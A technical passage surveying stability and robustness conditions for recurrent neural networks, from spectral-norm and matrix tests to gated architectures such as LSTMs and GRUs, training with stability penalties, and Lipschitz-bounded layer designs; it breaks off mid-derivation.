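The recurrent matrix W has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its spectral norm is 2.12, so the plain test fails. But the weight of 2 carries signals from the second neuron to the first, and no weight carries them back, so a disturbance can pass through the weight of 2 only once.

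We can account for this by giving the second neuron more weight and measuring the length of Δx as √(Δx₁² + (5Δx₂)²). In these units the matrix has rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0, 0.5), and its norm is about 0.7385, so each step shrinks differences. However, b increases to 5 because a change in u₂ now counts five times. The new length is never smaller than the ordinary one, so the incremental gain in ordinary units is at most 5/(1 − 0.7385) ≈ 19.1.

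Any weight above 8/3 gives a factor below 1. Larger weights bring the factor closer to 0.5 but raise b, and the best weight, about 5.1, barely improves on 19.1. Hanson gives the general version of this trade-off. If differences, measured by the length √(ΔxᵀPΔx), shrink by a factor of ρ per step, the bound in ordinary units is √κ · b/(1 − ρ), where b is also in ordinary units and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P. Here κ is 25, so √κ is the same factor of 5.

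This argument works only for some lengths, because the activation multiplies each neuron's difference by that neuron's slope, which is between 0 and 1. This cannot increase a length that weights the neurons separately, but it can increase one that mixes them. For example, |Δx₁ − Δx₂| is 0 for the difference (1, 1). If the first neuron has slope 1 and the second has slope 0, the difference becomes (1, 0) and |Δx₁ − Δx₂| rises to 1.

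### Comparing neurons one at a time

For the two-neuron network, one can find the exact gain by bounding each neuron separately. Let X₁ and X₂ be the ℓ2 norms over time of the two state differences, and U₁ and U₂ those of the two input differences. The second neuron gives X₂ ≤ 0.5X₂ + U₂, so X₂ ≤ 2U₂. The first gives X₁ ≤ 0.5X₁ + 2X₂ + U₁, so

X₁ ≤ 2U₁ + 8U₂.

The matrix with rows (2, 8) and (0, 2) has norm 4 + 2√5, so the incremental ℓ2 gain is at most about 8.47. Small constant inputs give ratios arbitrarily close to this bound, because tanh has a slope of almost 1 near zero and the state settles near x₁ = 2u₁ + 8u₂ and x₂ = 2u₂. The gain is therefore exactly 4 + 2√5, and the bound from the weighted norm is more than twice as large.

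For a general network, this method replaces every entry of W by its absolute value and gives a finite bound when the resulting matrix |W| has a spectral radius below 1. It can fail because it treats all connections as if they reinforced each other. *An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2023) gives an example where it does, a matrix with rows (0.4178, −0.8544) and (0.8199, 0.3573), which is close to a rotation. The matrix has a spectral norm of 0.957, so it passes the plain spectral-norm test, which gives a gain bound of about 23 for inputs that enter directly. Taking absolute values removes the minus sign and raises the spectral radius to 1.225, so this method gives no bound.

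Each test therefore succeeds on a matrix where the other fails. Searching for suitable weights, one per neuron, covers both cases. The plain test is the special case where all the weights are equal, and D'Amico and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist whenever the absolute-value test succeeds.

### The matrix test for a recurrent network

A semidefinite program can carry out this search and minimise the gain bound directly. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the same ingredients as LipSDP, with time in place of depth. The test covers the family of recurrent networks described earlier, where v is the input to the activations and w is their output. Take two runs and a quadratic storage function of their difference, V = ΔxᵀPΔx, where P has only positive eigenvalues. Give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for its slope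 inequality, and require that

V⁺ − V + 2 Σ λᵢ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|²

for all vectors Δx, Δw and Δu. The true activation makes every term of the sum non-negative, so in a real run

V⁺ − V ≤ γ²|Δu|² − |Δy|².

Add this up from time 0 to T. On the left, every value of V cancels except the first and the last. If the runs start from the same state, the first is zero, and the last is never negative. What remains is

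Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ² Σ|Δu|²,

so the incremental ℓ2 gain is at most γ. If the starting states differ, their initial storage is added to the right side.

For given weights, the requirement is an LMI in P, the multipliers and γ², and a solver can find the smallest γ². A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so one P is enough, whereas a deep feedforward network needs a separate storage matrix after each layer. The size of the problem therefore does not depend on the sequence length. If the inequality is strict, V also shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step when the inputs agree, so the network is contracting. Training under this condition requires a further change of variables, because the unknown weights then multiply the unknown λᵢ.

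The two-neuron network has a certificate simple enough to check by hand. Take Δy = Δx and V = 2Δx₁² + 36Δx₂². No activation changes by more than its input, so V⁺ is at most 2Δv₁² + 36Δv₂², where Δv₁ = 0.5Δx₁ + 2Δx₂ + Δu₁ and Δv₂ = 0.5Δx₂ + Δu₂. Multiplying out shows that

72|Δu|² − |Δx|² + V − 2Δv₁² − 36Δv₂²
= 36(Δu₂ − ½Δx₂)² + ½(Δx₁ − 4Δx₂ − 2Δu₁)² + (Δx₂ − 8Δu₁)² + 4Δu₁².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the gain is at most √72 ≈ 8.49, which is close to the exact value of 8.47. This storage function also just weights the two neurons separately, but its bound is less than half the earlier bound of 19.1. The earlier argument added the worst case for the state to the worst case for the input, though no single difference produces both.

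The matrix test also allows P to mix neurons, which helps when their effects cancel. Put the two ReLUs from the feedforward example into a loop:

x₁⁺ = ReLU(0.9(x₁ − x₂) + u₁),
x₂⁺ = ReLU(0.3(x₁ − x₂) + u₂).

The simpler tests all fail because they need a value below 1. The spectral norm of the recurrent matrix is 1.34, the spectral radius of its absolute values is 1.2, and the best separate weights also give 1.2. However, both neurons receive the same difference s = x₁ − x₂. If two runs have the same inputs, then Δs⁺ = 0.9αΔs − 0.3βΔs, where the slopes α and β lie between 0 and 1, so |Δs⁺| ≤ 0.9|Δs|. A storage function close to (Δx₁ − Δx₂)² therefore proves contraction, and the same reasoning with different inputs gives a gain of at most about 14.4.

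This proof depends on the slopes never being negative. If the activation were the absolute-value function, β could be −1 and the factor would be 1.2.

### The echo state property

D'Amico and colleagues derive a condition that needs only the Lipschitz constant of each activation, so it also applies to GELU and Swish. They consider networks x⁺ = f(Ax + Bu) in which f acts on each entry separately and may leave some entries unchanged. Such linear entries can, for example, store past inputs. Multiply each row of A by the Lipschitz constant of its activation to get a matrix Ã. The network is δISS if some symmetric P with only positive eigenvalues makes

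ÃᵀPÃ − P

have only negative eigenvalues, where P has no off-diagonal entries in the rows and columns of nonlinear neurons. In other words, Ã has to shorten every vector in a length that may mix the linear states but must weight each nonlinear neuron separately.

This condition is closely related to an older question about echo state networks. In these recurrent networks, the connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The network's state is useful only if it reflects the recent input rather than an arbitrary starting point. A network has the echo state property if the states of any two copies with the same input converge, wherever they start.

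One known test for the property is whether some diagonal matrix D makes ‖DWD⁻¹‖ less than 1. For networks whose activations all have Lipschitz constant 1, D'Amico and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to their own, with P = D². Passing it therefore guarantees δISS, which limits the effect of different inputs as well as ensuring convergence under a shared input.

The preprint by D'Amico and colleagues includes an echo state network with two neurons that feeds its output back into its state. The combined recurrent matrix has a spectral norm of 1.14, so the plain test fails. Most of this norm comes from the first neuron's outgoing weights, and the second neuron has little influence on the next state. They prove δISS with a diagonal P that gives the first neuron about three times the weight of the second.

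A spectral radius below 1 is not enough for the echo state property. Take two tanh neurons whose recurrent matrix has two identical rows, (2, −2) and (2, −2). Both eigenvalues are 0, so without input any small state dies out almost at once. Now hold the inputs at u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 100. The second neuron saturates at almost exactly 1, and the first follows

x₁⁺ = tanh(2x₁ − 2 + 2) = tanh(2x₁),

which, as before, has two stable resting states, so two copies with the same input can stay apart forever. The eigenvalues describe only the case where both neurons have slope 1. Saturating one neuron removes the negative feedback that balanced the other.

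### Fading memory

All the tests so far apply to the state equations, but many different state equations can produce the same input-output map. Hanson points out that one can add an unstable state that never affects the output. The enlarged network then fails every test of its state, although it computes the same outputs as before.

Boyd and Chua's definition of fading memory avoids this problem because it refers only to inputs and outputs. A map has fading memory if two inputs that were close in the recent past always give outputs that are close now. The distance between the inputs is measured by multiplying their difference at each past time by a weight that decreases to zero with age. For bounded inputs, Hanson shows how to convert between this property and the property that a finite window of inputs determines the output to a given accuracy.

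For a contracting network, the required window grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, by the formula above. A feedforward network that reads a sliding window can therefore replace a contracting recurrent one. Miller and Hardt prove that this also holds for training. In a contracting network, the gradient that reaches an input k steps back shrinks at least as fast as ρᵏ, so cutting off the history changes the gradient very little. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/t, then after N steps of gradient descent, a network trained with a window proportional to log N gives nearly the same predictions as one trained on the full history. In their simulations, the bound behind this result failed for larger step sizes, such as a constant one.

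An equivalent feedforward network without shared weights needs k times as many weights as the recurrent network to cover a window of k steps.

### Can stable networks match unstable ones?

Miller and Hardt tested whether a contraction constraint makes networks perform worse on real data. They first trained ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs, each with one recurrent layer, on four tasks without the constraint, and chose the training settings that worked best. All of these networks were unstable by the definition above. They then retrained each one with the same settings but enforced stability after every update. They did this by reducing any singular value of W that had reached 1 in the ordinary networks, and by rescaling the weights of the LSTMs to satisfy a sufficient condition for stability.

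The tasks were to predict the next notes in Bach chorales, label the words in airline queries, and predict the next word or character of English text.

| Task and measure | RNN | Stable RNN | LSTM | Stable LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chorales, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Airline queries, F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words, perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
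| Characters, bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The stability constraint made little difference to the ordinary networks, and the stable one was slightly better at predicting words. The constraint made the LSTMs clearly worse on both language tasks. The stable LSTM was no better than the stable ordinary network at predicting characters, although the LSTM had been better without the constraint.

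Some of that loss probably comes from the particular condition rather than from stability itself. Miller and Hardt satisfied the condition by keeping the forget gate below 0.64, and at 0.64 only about 1 per cent of the original memory remains after ten steps. The stable LSTMs also used settings chosen for the unstable ones.

Miller and Hardt argue that requiring stability reduces performance less than the table suggests, because the unconstrained LSTMs were already stable on real text. They fed real inputs to the trained networks and used gradient ascent to look for pairs of states that moved apart. Even the worst pairs they found were closer together after about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. This agrees with Laurent and von Brecht's result for text input. However, such a search can miss worse pairs, and a network that contracts only over 80 steps can still amplify differences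 for many steps before that. A limit on every step rules out this amplification.

On the chorales, unstable networks predicted unseen music better than stable ones when trained on short sequences. The best of them could multiply the difference between two states by about 3.5 in one step. With longer training sequences, this factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared.

Since a contracting network cannot have long-term memory, Miller and Hardt conclude that whenever one performs as well as an unstable network, either the task doesn't need such memory or the unstable network doesn't have it. The training method may have favoured this outcome. The word models were trained with gradients propagated through only 35 steps, so training did not directly optimize them to retain information for longer.

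Stability can even improve a model when the system that produced the data is also stable. Revay and colleagues simulated four carts joined by springs and dampers, and trained networks with 10 state variables to predict the last cart's position from the force on the first. The training forces had a standard deviation of 3 newtons. When the test forces were much weaker or stronger, the errors of an LSTM and an ordinary recurrent network rose quickly, while those of the stable networks rose slowly. A network trained under the matrix test with no fixed limit on its gain had the lowest errors throughout. It fitted the training conditions about as well as the LSTM, with a much lower observed sensitivity. For networks trained with a fixed gain limit, the certified bounds were close to the sensitivity found by a search. Each pass through the training data took about twice as long for the stable networks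 as for the LSTM.

### Tasks that need a long memory

A contracting network can still hold information for a long time if ρ is close to 1. Suppose a single tanh neuron has to keep two states at least 0.2 apart through 1,000 steps of identical input. The states start at most 2 apart, so ρ¹⁰⁰⁰ has to be at least 0.1, and ρ at least 0.9977. With b = 1, the gain bound b/(1 − ρ) is at least about 435.

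The true gain may be much smaller than the simple bound. If the two cases differ only in an input pulse, +1 in one and −1 in the other, a difference of 0.2 that lasts 1,000 steps implies that the ℓ2 gain is at least 3.2, not that it is in the hundreds. Long memory therefore makes the simple bound large even when the network might not be very sensitive.

Integrators conflict more strongly with stability. Controllers use them to remove a constant error by adding it up over time. D'Amico and colleagues prove that a control loop with an integrator cannot be δISS if the controlled system has a bounded output, as a tanh network does. If the target lies outside the range the output can reach, the error never disappears and the integrator's state grows without bound. With a reachable target, the state can stay bounded, so a finite difference in input leads to an unbounded difference in state.

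Many forecasting problems fall between these extremes. The influence of old events fades, but more slowly than any exponential. *The Cost of Long Memory* (Song, 2026) calculates what a contracting network loses on such a problem. The target is a weighted sum of past random shocks, where the shock at lag j has weight cj^(−α) and α is greater than 1. In a network that contracts by ρ at every step, the average linear effect of that shock is at most a constant times ρʲ⁻¹. For example, with weights j^(−1.5), ρ = 0.9 and a constant of 1, the target's weight exceeds this bound from lag 60 onwards and is about 34 times the bound at lag 100.

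The missing weight sets a minimum forecast error that training cannot reduce while ρ and the constant stay fixed. A network can reach a small mean squared error τ only if the margin −log ρ is at most a constant times τ^(1/(2α−1)) log(e/τ). For α = 1.5, reducing the mean squared error by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the largest permitted margin by a factor of about 100, ignoring the logarithmic factor. When ρ is near 1, the margin is approximately 1 − ρ, so the gain bound b/(1 − ρ) must grow by about the same factor.

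The number of state variables is much less of an obstacle. Song proves that, for linear states whose decay rates can approach 1, the number needed grows only with the square of log(1/τ). A sum of many exponentials, some of them decaying very slowly, can approximate a power law well over a long range, but extra states don't help if they all have to decay quickly.

Song tested this on artificial data with a linear state-space model, in which each state variable decays at its own rate, and fixed an upper limit on ρ. The widest model left about 0.0007 per cent of the target's variance unexplained when the target's influence decayed exponentially at that limit, 1.1 per cent when it decayed as a power law, and 4.5 per cent when it decayed exponentially but more slowly than the limit. The error on the slower exponential hardly changed with the number of states, even though an exponential is the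 easiest shape for such a model to produce, so the rate of decay mattered more than its shape.

Raising the limit on ρ towards 1 steadily improved the linear model on the power-law target. A nonlinear gated network stopped improving beyond a moderate value of ρ and kept a residual error. This is consistent with the theory, in which a small margin is necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. The targets contained no noise and the models had only 64 steps of context, so the percentages don't measure how much accuracy a stable model would lose on real forecasts.

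## What conditions do LSTM, GRU and other gated networks need?

In gated networks such as the LSTM, each gate, or multiplier between 0 and 1, is the sigmoid s of a weighted sum of the input u and the state x:

f = s(Wu + Rx + b).

The tests for classical recurrent networks don't cover gates, because a gate and the quantity it multiplies can both depend on the state. Take two runs a and b and split the difference between their products:

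fᵃxᵃ − fᵇxᵇ = fᵃ(xᵃ − xᵇ) + (fᵃ − fᵇ)xᵇ.

The first term is never larger than the old difference. The second is the change in the gate times the state. If a slightly different input moves the gate from 0.5 to 0.525, the product changes by 0.025 when the stored value is 1, but by 25 when it is 1,000. A proof of δISS for a gated network therefore starts by finding a box that the state cannot leave. It also needs a limit on the input, since a large input can push a gate arbitrarily close to 1. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) collects the conditions for several architectures and assumes that every input lies between −1 and 1.

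### The chaos-free network, step by step

The shortest complete proof concerns the chaos-free network, the simple gated design by Laurent and von Brecht. One layer computes

x⁺ = f ∘ tanh(x) + i ∘ c, with c = tanh(W_c u + b_c),

where ∘ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f and the input gate i depend on both u and x, but the candidate c, which is the new content, depends only on u. In this proof |x| means the largest entry of x in magnitude, and ‖R‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of R.

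De Carli and colleagues first bound the state. Each entry of the next state x⁺ is the sum of two products whose factors all have magnitude at most 1, so each entry stays between −2 and 2.

Inside this box, the weighted sum that enters the forget gate cannot exceed some number v, so the gate cannot exceed f̄ = s(v), which is below 1. Here v is the largest row sum of absolute values in the matrix made of 2W_f, 2R_f and b_f side by side. The factors of 2 are there because the state, and the input to any layer after the first, can reach 2. Since |tanh(x)| ≤ |x| and i is at most 1,

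|x⁺| ≤ f̄|x| + ‖W_c‖|u| + |b_c|.

The geometric series then gives ISS, with an extra constant for the bias. The argument holds for any weights, so every chaos-free network is ISS.

For δISS, apply the split to both products:

Δx⁺ = fᵃ(tanh xᵃ − tanh xᵇ) + (fᵃ − fᵇ) tanh xᵇ + iᵃ(cᵃ − cᵇ) + (iᵃ − iᵇ)cᵇ.

Let D be the size of the state difference, E the size of the input difference and c̄ the largest magnitude that the candidate can reach. The sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, which gives these bounds:

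| Term | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| fᵃ(tanh xᵃ − tanh xᵇ) | f̄D |
| (fᵃ − fᵇ) tanh xᵇ | ¼(‖R_f‖D + ‖W_f‖E) |
| iᵃ(cᵃ − cᵇ) | ‖W_c‖E |
| (iᵃ − iᵇ)cᵇ | ¼(‖R_i‖D + ‖W_i‖E)c̄ |

Adding them up gives D⁺ ≤ ρD + ΓE, with

ρ = f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖c̄ and Γ = ‖W_c‖ + ¼‖W_f‖ + ¼‖W_i‖c̄.

If ρ is below 1, the layer is δISS, and its incremental ℓ∞ gain from input to state is at most Γ/(1 − ρ). A stack of layers is δISS if every layer meets the condition, because differences pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

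The condition mainly limits how strongly the gates react to the state. The matrix R_f affects the condition both directly and by raising f̄, which is never below 1/2. Even with all other weights at zero, the condition fails once ‖R_f‖ exceeds about 0.74.

### What a broken condition means

De Carli and colleagues trained chaos-free networks without enforcing the condition, and they consistently violated it. The networks may still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It adds worst cases that cannot occur together. For example, tanh reaches its maximum slope of 1 only at zero, where the factor tanh xᵇ in the second term vanishes.

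A single chaos-free neuron shows how much this can matter:

x⁺ = s(x)·tanh(x) + ½ tanh(u).

For this neuron, f̄ = s(2) ≈ 0.88 and ¼‖R_f‖ = 0.25, so ρ ≈ 1.13 and the condition fails. But the slope of s(x)·tanh(x) never exceeds 0.61 in magnitude, so every step shrinks state differences, and the neuron is still δISS with an incremental gain below 1.3.

Other chaos-free networks lack δISS. If the forget gate is almost closed and a constant input holds the candidate near 1, a neuron whose input gate is s(10x − 5) follows x⁺ ≈ s(10x − 5). This map has two stable equilibria, one near 0 and one near 1.

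Conditions for other gated networks have the same weakness. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) calls those for the gated recurrent unit (GRU) conservative because they rely on worst-case norms and global Lipschitz constants. Some evidence suggests that training can also produce stable networks without stability constraints. In *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026) trained unconstrained GRUs to estimate the state of a real mobile robot and found that they converged to contracting dynamics. A network with guaranteed contraction still did better on this task and trained more reliably.

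### Gates that ignore the state

If R_f and R_i are zero, ρ reduces to f̄, which is always below 1. De Carli and colleagues call this model the decoupled-gate network and prove that it is δISS for any weights. Its gates depend only on the layer's input. In a deep network, each layer above the first receives the state of the layer below, so its gates can still respond to past inputs.

The guarantee does not limit the size of the gain. Because 1/(1 − s(v)) = 1 + eᵛ, the gain bound for one layer is Γ(1 + eᵛ), which grows exponentially with the gate's weights. At v = 5, it is 149 times Γ. A useful bound therefore requires a cap on the gate. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) caps the gate in gated state-space models by limiting the row norms of the gate's weights.

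### The LSTM

An LSTM has two state vectors, a memory cell x and an output h:

x⁺ = f ∘ x + i ∘ c,
h⁺ = o ∘ tanh(x⁺).

The three gates and the candidate all depend on u and h. The old cell value does not pass through tanh before the forget gate multiplies it, so no single box works for all weights. If f̄, ī, ō and c̄ are the largest magnitudes of the gates and the candidate, a cell that starts within

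X = īc̄/(1 − f̄)

stays within it. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, X is 100 times the most that one step can write.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, proved that an LSTM is ISS if

f̄ + ōī‖R_c‖ < 1,

where ‖R‖ is now the spectral norm. This limits the loop in which the cell feeds the output, the output feeds the candidate and the candidate feeds the cell. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) gives a counterpart in the ℓ∞ norm.

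For δISS, Terzi and colleagues bound the differences in x and h separately, which gives a 2 by 2 matrix whose spectral radius must be below 1. They express this as two inequalities, but the second follows from the first, which rearranges to

ōα < (1 − f̄)(1 − q),

with α = ¼‖R_f‖X + ī‖R_c‖ + ¼‖R_i‖c̄ and q = ¼ tanh(X)‖R_o‖. The number α measures how strongly a difference in the output can affect the next cell value, and q measures its effect through the output gate.

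In α, the factor X multiplies ‖R_f‖, and X contains 1/(1 − f̄). The largest permitted ‖R_f‖ therefore shrinks in proportion to (1 − f̄)². Raising f̄ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces this limit by a factor of 100. An LSTM that meets this condition can hardly have both a long memory and a forget gate that reacts strongly to the state.

Terzi and colleagues trained an LSTM with seven units under this condition. Its forget gate could reach 0.82, and the spectral radius was 0.95. Training under the condition shrank the recurrent weights into each of the three gates to a norm of 0.01, while those into the candidate had a norm of 0.4, so the result was close to a decoupled-gate network.

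In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) relax the condition by shrinking the box. The original bounds on the gates assume that h can reach 1, but h cannot exceed ō tanh(X). Using this smaller limit in the gate bounds lowers f̄ and X, which lowers the limit on h again. Each round makes the condition easier to meet, provided the network starts inside the smaller box, as it does if it starts from zero. They also keep the sign of each gate's bias, whereas in the original formula a bias of −2, which helps to close the forget gate, raises f̄ as much as a bias of +2.

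The same analysis gives an upper bound on the recovery time, which is the number of steps after a burst of wrong inputs until the output is within a chosen tolerance of what it would otherwise have been. The calculation starts from the largest state difference that fits in the box and counts the steps until the bound on that difference is small enough, so it needs no data. For the LSTM by Terzi and colleagues, the bound on the state difference takes roughly 145 steps to fall to 0.01, or about 24 minutes at one step every 10 seconds.

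### The GRU and the minimal gated unit

A GRU has a single state, and one gate z decides both how much to keep and how much to write:

x⁺ = z ∘ x + (1 − z) ∘ c, with c = tanh(W_c u + R_c(f ∘ x) + b_c).

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state in that range stays there whatever the network's weights are. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) also shows that a state outside the range enters it after finitely many steps.

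With ‖R‖ again the largest row sum, their condition for ISS is f̄‖R_c‖ < 1. It does not involve z, because averaging the state with something smaller cannot enlarge it. Their condition for δISS inside the box is

‖R_c‖(f̄ + ¼‖R_f‖) < 1 − ¼‖R_z‖(1 + c̄)/(1 − z̄).

The left side bounds how much the candidate can amplify a state difference. The two terms in the bracket come from splitting the product f ∘ x, whose second factor is at most 1. On the right, a change in z has an effect proportional to the gap between the old state and the candidate, which is at most 1 + c̄. Dividing by 1 − z̄ makes the limit much stricter when z can get close to 1, because the network then replaces little of its old state and contracts slowly. For instance, if the weighted sum entering z can reach 3, then 1/(1 − z̄) is 21 and ‖R_z‖ must stay below 0.19.

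The minimal gated unit uses one gate for both jobs of the GRU's two gates, which saves a third of the parameters:

x⁺ = (1 − f) ∘ x + f ∘ c,

with the same formula for c. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, prove that it is ISS if f̄‖R_c‖ < 1 and δISS if

f̄ + f̄²‖R_c‖ + ¼‖R_f‖(f̄‖R_c‖ + c̄ + 1) < 1.

This condition is stricter than necessary. The first f̄ is a bound on 1 − f, and one factor of f̄ in the second term is a bound on f. Since f and 1 − f add up to 1, they cannot both be large. With R_f = 0 and f̄ = 0.73, the inequality requires ‖R_c‖ to be below 0.50. Treating the update as a weighted average, as in the GRU proof, requires only f̄‖R_c‖ < 1, which allows ‖R_c‖ up to 1.37.

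A further design combines the LSTM and the GRU. In *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (De Carli, Previtali and colleagues, 2026), each unit learns its own blend of the two mechanisms. On a benchmark circuit, the blend reduced the prediction error to 3.50 millivolts, from 3.71 for the LSTM and 3.94 for the GRU trained alongside it. The paper proves no stability condition, and a blend can lose the boundedness that both parents have. A unit with the LSTM's separate input gate and the GRU's direct output lacks both the LSTM's bounded output and the GRU's averaging. With suitable weights and no input, it follows

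x⁺ = s(x)·x + ½ tanh(x),

which grows from any positive starting value, eventually by about 1/2 per step.

### Enforcing a condition during training

Standard training software minimises a loss and does not accept inequalities as constraints, so the usual solution is to add a penalty to the loss. Bonassi and colleagues define the residual as the left side of the δISS inequality minus the right side, so a negative residual means that the condition holds. When the residual is above −0.05, the penalty rises with it. Below −0.05, the slope is 100 times smaller, so the penalty is less likely to reduce accuracy by pushing the margin higher than necessary.

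A penalty encourages stability but does not guarantee it, so Bonassi and colleagues stop training only when every layer satisfies the condition and the validation error has stopped falling. The guarantee comes from checking the condition on the finished network, which requires only a few norms computed from its weights.

They tested the method on a simulated plant in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks. Accuracy is given as a fit, where 100 per cent is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. The constrained GRU reached 97.05 per cent and an unconstrained one 97.21 per cent, but the constrained network needed 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. The plant appeared to be δISS in 2,000 random simulations, so the constraint matched the system. The test therefore gives little evidence about how the method would perform on plants that are not δISS.

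The unconstrained GRU's residuals were above 3,000. The factor 1/(1 − z̄) grows exponentially with the weights, so one row whose absolute weights sum to about 8 can produce a residual of this size. Residuals this large therefore don't mean the network was thousands of times too sensitive.

For the minimal gated unit, training normally starts in violation of the condition. The standard initial bias of 1 makes f̄ at least 0.73, and the standard random choice of R_c has row sums of at least 1, so the first two terms alone exceed 1.26. De Carli and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the initial weights until they met the condition, a warm start. They also tried a projection that returns ‖R_c‖ to at most 0.99 after every update, which ensures ISS but not δISS. They ran each method 30 times on a simulated reactor in which an alkaline flow controls the acidity (pH) of a mixture:

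| Training method | Typical share of epochs meeting the δISS condition |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% |
| Penalty | 80% |
| Penalty and warm start | 85% |
| Penalty and projection | over 90% |

The projection clearly reduced accuracy, so they preferred the penalty with a warm start. In every constrained run, they kept the most accurate network that met the condition.

Requiring stability reduced accuracy more on measurements from the Silverbox, a real electronic circuit that behaves like a vibrating spring, than on the tanks. On the main test, the stable minimal gated unit had an error of 6.88 millivolts and a stable GRU had an error of 24.38, compared with 2.80 for an unconstrained GRU from earlier work. The stable minimal gated unit's error is therefore about 2.5 times that of the unconstrained GRU, a loss of accuracy that De Carli and colleagues describe as marginal.

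### How accurate are the networks that need no penalty?

De Carli and colleagues compared the chaos-free and decoupled-gate networks with published results for penalised networks of the same size, on the pH reactor and the four tanks:

| Network | δISS guarantee | Fit, pH reactor | Fit, four tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos-free | none after training | 96.1% | 94.03% |
| Decoupled-gate | always | 95.6% | 92.55% |
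| LSTM | penalty, then check | 96.5% | not tested |
| GRU | penalty, then check | not tested | 97.0% (other data) |

On the pH reactor, the decoupled-gate network was less than one percentage point behind the constrained LSTM, and it has no penalty to tune. Each figure comes from a single test sequence, so the ranking could change on a different sequence.

The GRU's lead on the tanks is harder to judge because its 97.0 per cent comes from the earlier study, which trained and tested it on different data from the same plant. The figures for the other two networks are averages over 45 training runs with noisier measurements. About half of the gap between the chaos-free and decoupled-gate networks comes from the first 25 steps, before they have recovered from an incorrect starting state. Without those steps, the chaos-free network reaches 96.22 per cent and the decoupled-gate network 95.50 per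 cent.

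## Can a network be built so that the bound always holds?

The decoupled-gate network is δISS whatever its weights are, so training cannot break that guarantee, but its gain can still be very large. Many uses require a stronger guarantee that the network's Lipschitz constant or incremental gain never exceeds a number γ chosen before training.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and the bound requires |w| ≤ 1. There are three ways to enforce this:

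- A penalty adds a multiple of |w| to the training loss. This pulls w down, but w may still end up at 1.02, so someone has to check the result.
- A projection lets the optimiser take its usual step and then moves w to the nearest permitted value, for example from 1.3 back to 1.
- A direct parameterisation trains a free number v and computes w = v/√(1 + v²). Every v gives a permitted w, so there is nothing to check or correct.

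In a real network, how hard projection is depends on the bound. Limiting the spectral norm of one matrix only requires reducing its largest singular values, as Miller and Hardt did for their recurrent networks. LipSDP's bound is harder to enforce, because the unknown weights multiply the unknown multipliers and the permitted weights do not form a convex set. In *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester report that at around 1,000 neurons, a major bottleneck arises both from projections onto this set and from barrier methods, which add a term to the loss that grows without limit at the edge of the set. A network with a direct parameterisation can be trained with ordinary gradient descent alone.

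### Bounding each matrix

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. A layer with ReLU or tanh activations meets this condition if its weight matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. Multiplying both the network's input and its output by √γ then changes the bound from 1 to γ.

Spectral normalisation trains a free matrix V and uses

W = V/‖V‖.

The largest stretch factor of W is then exactly 1. Software usually estimates ‖V‖ by repeated multiplication, which approaches the true value from below, so the norm of W can slightly exceed 1 until the estimate converges. A bigger drawback is that the division shrinks every direction by the same factor. If V has singular values 10 and 1, W has singular values 1 and 0.1. Five such layers in a row could shrink part of the signal by a factor of 100,000.

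Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. One way to build them is the Cayley transform, which takes any square matrix X, forms Z = X − Xᵀ and sets

W = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z).

Since Zᵀ = −Z, the product sᵀZs is 0 for every vector s. The vectors (I + Z)s and (I − Z)s therefore have the same length, √(|s|² + |Zs|²), and W maps the first to the second. With two neurons, W is a rotation, and the free parameter sets its angle.

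The inverse in this formula takes time to compute for large matrices. Almost-orthogonal layers, which Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert introduced in 2022, only rescale the columns of V. Let M = VᵀV, let tᵢ be the sum of the absolute values in row i of M, and divide column i of V by √tᵢ to get W. This works because 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ², so

|Vx|² = Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σ |Mᵢⱼ|(xᵢ² + xⱼ²)/2 = Σ tᵢxᵢ².

After the rescaling, the right side becomes |x|², so the norm of W is at most 1. If the columns of V are orthogonal, W preserves lengths. Otherwise, the absolute values remove any cancellation between columns, and the rescaling may make W smaller than necessary.

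### Bounding the matrix and activation together

Layers that use slope restriction can allow larger weights. The convex potential layer (Laurent Meunier and colleagues, 2022) is a residual layer that computes

h − (2/‖W‖²) W·ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

for any matrix W. Let Δh be a change in its input, Δv = WᵀΔh the change that reaches the ReLUs and Δw the change in their outputs. Expanding the square and using |WΔw|² ≤ ‖W‖²|Δw|² shows that the squared change in the layer's output is at most

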